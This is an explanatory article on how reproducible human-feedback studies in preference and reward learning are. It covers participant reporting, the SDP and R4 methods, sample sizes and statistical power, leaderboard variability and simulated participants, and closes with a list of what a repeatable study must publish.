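A review of 45 preference-learning studies found that more than half of the algorithms published from 2012 to 2024 had never been tested with anyone except the researchers who built them. The review excludes work on language models, purely theoretical work and papers that appeared only as preprints. It is part of *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024), and is cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, a later paper by one of the same teams that introduces a method called R4.

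The finding is sound as a rough estimate, but the majority is very small. The review lists 22 studies with outside participants and 23 without, and one paper appears in both groups. Counting that paper only as a study with participants would make the split even. The list also omits the Preference Transformer and Uni-RLHF.

Of the studies that involved outsiders, only 41% included non-experts, and none gave enough information about participants' backgrounds by Muslimani and Taylor's standard. Four don't report how many people took part. For the other 18, the review lists between 4 and 143 participants, with a median of 19. These counts should be read with care, because the review lists 50 people for the Apple crowd study, which had 2,033 participants, 50 of whom judged each pair.

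Kim and colleagues both labelled the training data and judged the finished policies. For the four mazes, they compared pairs of runs from policies trained with different reward models, in 40 sets per comparison, and preferred those trained with the transformer. They hid which policy had produced each run, so they could not deliberately favour their own method, but they brought the same idea of good behaviour to both jobs. The result shows that the policies satisfied the people who had labelled the data, but it doesn't predict what other people would choose. They also skipped pairs in which both policies had failed, so the result doesn't reflect how often both failed.

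Muslimani and Taylor recruited 16 people and reported their gender, age group, ethnicity, education and field. Twelve of the 16 worked or studied in AI. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, the participants compared two-second clips of a pendulum or of a pole on a cart, with a limit of 40 or 48 comparisons. The new method, SDP, first gives the lowest possible reward to 50,000 steps of random behaviour, so that people don't have to spend time rejecting it. On both tasks, SDP did better than the same learning algorithm without that step, either in final performance or over all of training.

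The paper also reports that SDP worked equally well for different groups of people, but the experiment was too small to show that. On the pendulum task, policies trained by people from outside computer science averaged 328, and those trained by computer scientists averaged 642. With seven participants on that task, even this gap was not statistically significant. A repeat with 70 people might find a large difference or none.

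### Eight people with their own rating scales

R4 learns from ratings of single clips instead of comparisons, and its human study shows how much individuals can differ. At each training step, the method takes one clip from each rating class and ranks these clips by the total reward that the reward model predicts. It then measures how far the predicted ranks are from the ratings. Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference:

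$$L = \frac{(0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-0)^2}{3} = 0.67$$

The loss is zero when the two orders match. In practice, the method uses a smooth approximation of the ranks, because a network can't learn from ranks that jump from one whole number to the next.

An older method, rating-based reinforcement learning, assigns each class a fixed range of returns and moves the predicted return of every clip in the class towards the middle of that range. With three equal ranges between 0 and 1, it would move all "good" clips towards 0.83, even if one were clearly better than another. R4 uses only the order of the classes, so it doesn't require an estimate of how far apart a person considers "fair" and "good".

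Eight people, four men and four women, each rated 100 clips of a reaching robot arm, a hopper or both. The number of rating classes they chose ranged from 4 to 12, and some put only one clip in a class. They often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar task rewards. The simulated raters in the same paper could not do this, because they assigned ratings by dividing the task reward into ranges.

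The researchers trained five reward models per person on each task, then used each model to train a policy in the simulator. On both tasks, policies learned faster and reached higher returns with R4 than with the older method. The workload was low, at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

This is better evidence than one pooled average because the paper also gives results for each person and releases the ratings, so another team can check whether R4's advantage depends on one or two participants. But eight people are too few to show how well the method would work across the full range of rating habits. A class with a single clip is a particular risk because R4 uses one clip from every class at each step. It would use that clip every time, and one careless rating could affect all of training. The scores also come from the task reward, which doesn't show whether participants would have liked the resulting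 behaviour.

### Repeating human judgements of text

Researchers who evaluate text with human judges have studied their own reporting more closely. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from the main language-technology conferences in full. Each paper used people to judge long pieces of AI-written text. They checked each paper for 20 items that a reader would need to repeat the evaluation. The median paper reported 7 items, though they had expected most to report 15 or 16. Only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20.

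| Item | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| What the judges assessed, such as accuracy | 98% |
| Number of texts judged | 85% |
| Number of judges | 77% |
| Instructions to the judges | about half |
| Agreement between judges | 46% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Steps to ensure the quality of judgements | 22% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence intervals | 9% |

These percentages are generous, because a paper got credit for even partial information on an item. A paper that mentioned "three annotators" got credit for reporting the number of judges even if it didn't describe who they were. Among the papers that did describe their judges in some way, 13% used their own authors as judges.

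The coding had some errors. On a test set of five papers, the coders matched the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions. The paper gives 73% for the same kind of question in a sample paragraph it offers as a model of good reporting. The mismatch shows how easily such details go wrong, even in a paper about reporting. Neither figure changes the conclusion, since the typical paper falls so far short of 15 items.

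None of the 284 papers calculated in advance how many judgements it needed, and this omission alone can make results hard to repeat. The median study evaluated 170 texts. If people prefer one model's text to another's 55% of the time, a study with 170 comparisons has only about a 26% chance of finding a statistically significant preference. Even if one team finds it, a second team that repeats the study perfectly will probably fail to confirm it. A study would need about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of finding the preference.

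People who try to repeat published evaluations find that details are missing. A 2023 paper by Anja Belz, Craig Thomson and others, cited by Mei and colleagues, lists the obstacles in its title as "missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws". Its subtitle describes assessing the reproducibility of earlier human evaluations as an impossibility. Belz and Thomson have since published a third version of a standard data sheet for recording how an evaluation was done. Such forms help only if researchers fill them in accurately, and Mei and colleagues note that reviewers rarely check.

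Among papers that could use human evaluation, the share that do has also fallen. By Mei and colleagues' automated count, it was 66% at the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics and 44% in 2025. Many researchers now use AI judges and test them against people. An unrepeatable human evaluation can therefore do more damage than before, because other studies may rely on the AI judge that researchers validated with it.

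Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena collect far more judgements than a typical study, but nobody can repeat the vote under the same conditions because the visitors and their questions keep changing. Close rankings can also reverse by chance. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 51% of the time. After 2,000 votes between the two, B will still be ahead about 19% of the time. Telling them apart with the same 80% reliability as above takes nearly 20,000 votes.

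A change in the mix of voters can reverse the ranking of two models, however many votes are collected. Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B 60% of the time and everyone else prefers it 47% of the time. If programmers cast 30% of the votes, A wins 50.9% overall. If their share falls to 20%, A wins 49.6% and drops below B, although the models and each voter's preferences are the same. Others can detect such a shift if the leaderboard publishes its votes by type of question, but not if it publishes only the ranking.

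### Simulated participants

A simulated participant is a program that answers in place of a person, such as a scripted teacher or a language model instructed to act as a certain kind of user. A script lets any team repeat the "human" part of a study exactly, but the evidence is mixed on whether people would behave the way the simulation does.

In the R4 study, policies trained on simulated ratings did only slightly better than those trained on human ratings. Muslimani and Taylor found that SDP performed similarly with simulated and human teachers on the pole-and-cart task. In both studies, using only simulated participants would have led to the same conclusion about the method.

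On Kim and colleagues' four hopper and walker datasets, the small network and the transformer scored almost the same with scripted labels, averaging 79.6 and 80.1. With human labels they averaged 62.4 and 83.7, a gap due mostly to hopper-medium-replay. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite result, so it isn't certain that the transformer's advantage came from the labellers being human. Either way, a test with scripted labels alone would have missed the transformer's main advantage in Kim and colleagues' study.

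The design of the simulation can also determine which method performs best. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment with synthetic feedback in which algorithms learned reliably only if the feedback had the form the algorithms assumed. If researchers write a simulated trainer to match one algorithm's assumptions, that algorithm will therefore tend to perform best. The simulated users in Cai and Li's test had the same weakness.

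A language model may imitate people more closely than a short script does, but it is harder to keep unchanged because its provider can update or withdraw it. After an update, the same prompt may give different answers. Using a model with downloadable weights solves this problem, but it does not make the answers more like those a person would give.

Simulated participants are most useful before and after a human study. Beforehand, they can expose faults in the code and help estimate how many people the study needs. Afterwards, they give other teams an inexpensive way to check that the published code works. Neither use replaces the human study, because if a paper claims that people will prefer a method or find it easier to teach, some of the evidence has to come from people who did not invent the method.

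### What a repeatable study must publish

Mei and colleagues show that a single paragraph can hold most of the essentials of a human evaluation, with the instructions and screenshots in an appendix. A study that trains a policy on human labels has more to document. Another team would need the following:

- **The material that labellers saw:** every pair of clips as video files, with the recorded states and actions behind them and the rule for choosing the pairs. New labellers can then judge exactly the same behaviour even if the simulator software no longer runs.
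- **The instructions:** the full text, the worked examples, any practice round and a picture of the screen, including any reward or score that it displayed.
- **The labellers:** how many there were, how the team recruited and paid them, what they knew about the task, and whether any of them were authors.
- **Each person's answers:** one row per answer with an anonymous code for the person, the time taken, ties, skipped pairs and answers that the team later discarded, along with the reason. A majority label alone is not enough.
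- **Agreement before filtering:** a set of pairs that at least two people judged independently, so that others can estimate how often new labellers would disagree.
- **The training details:** the code, software versions and settings for every method, including the baselines and any rescaling of the learned reward.
- **The score of every run:** with eight separate scores, a reader can see at once that a method worked once and failed seven times.
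- **Comparison runs on the same data:** results with the task reward, a constant reward and scripted labels for the same pairs, which help to locate the cause when a later study disagrees.
- **The final human test:** recordings of the finished policies, how the team selected them, who judged them, what the judges knew, every vote, and the calculation behind the number of votes.
- **Any AI judge or simulated participant:** the exact model version, the prompt and settings, the raw answers, and its agreement with people on a random sample of the same material.
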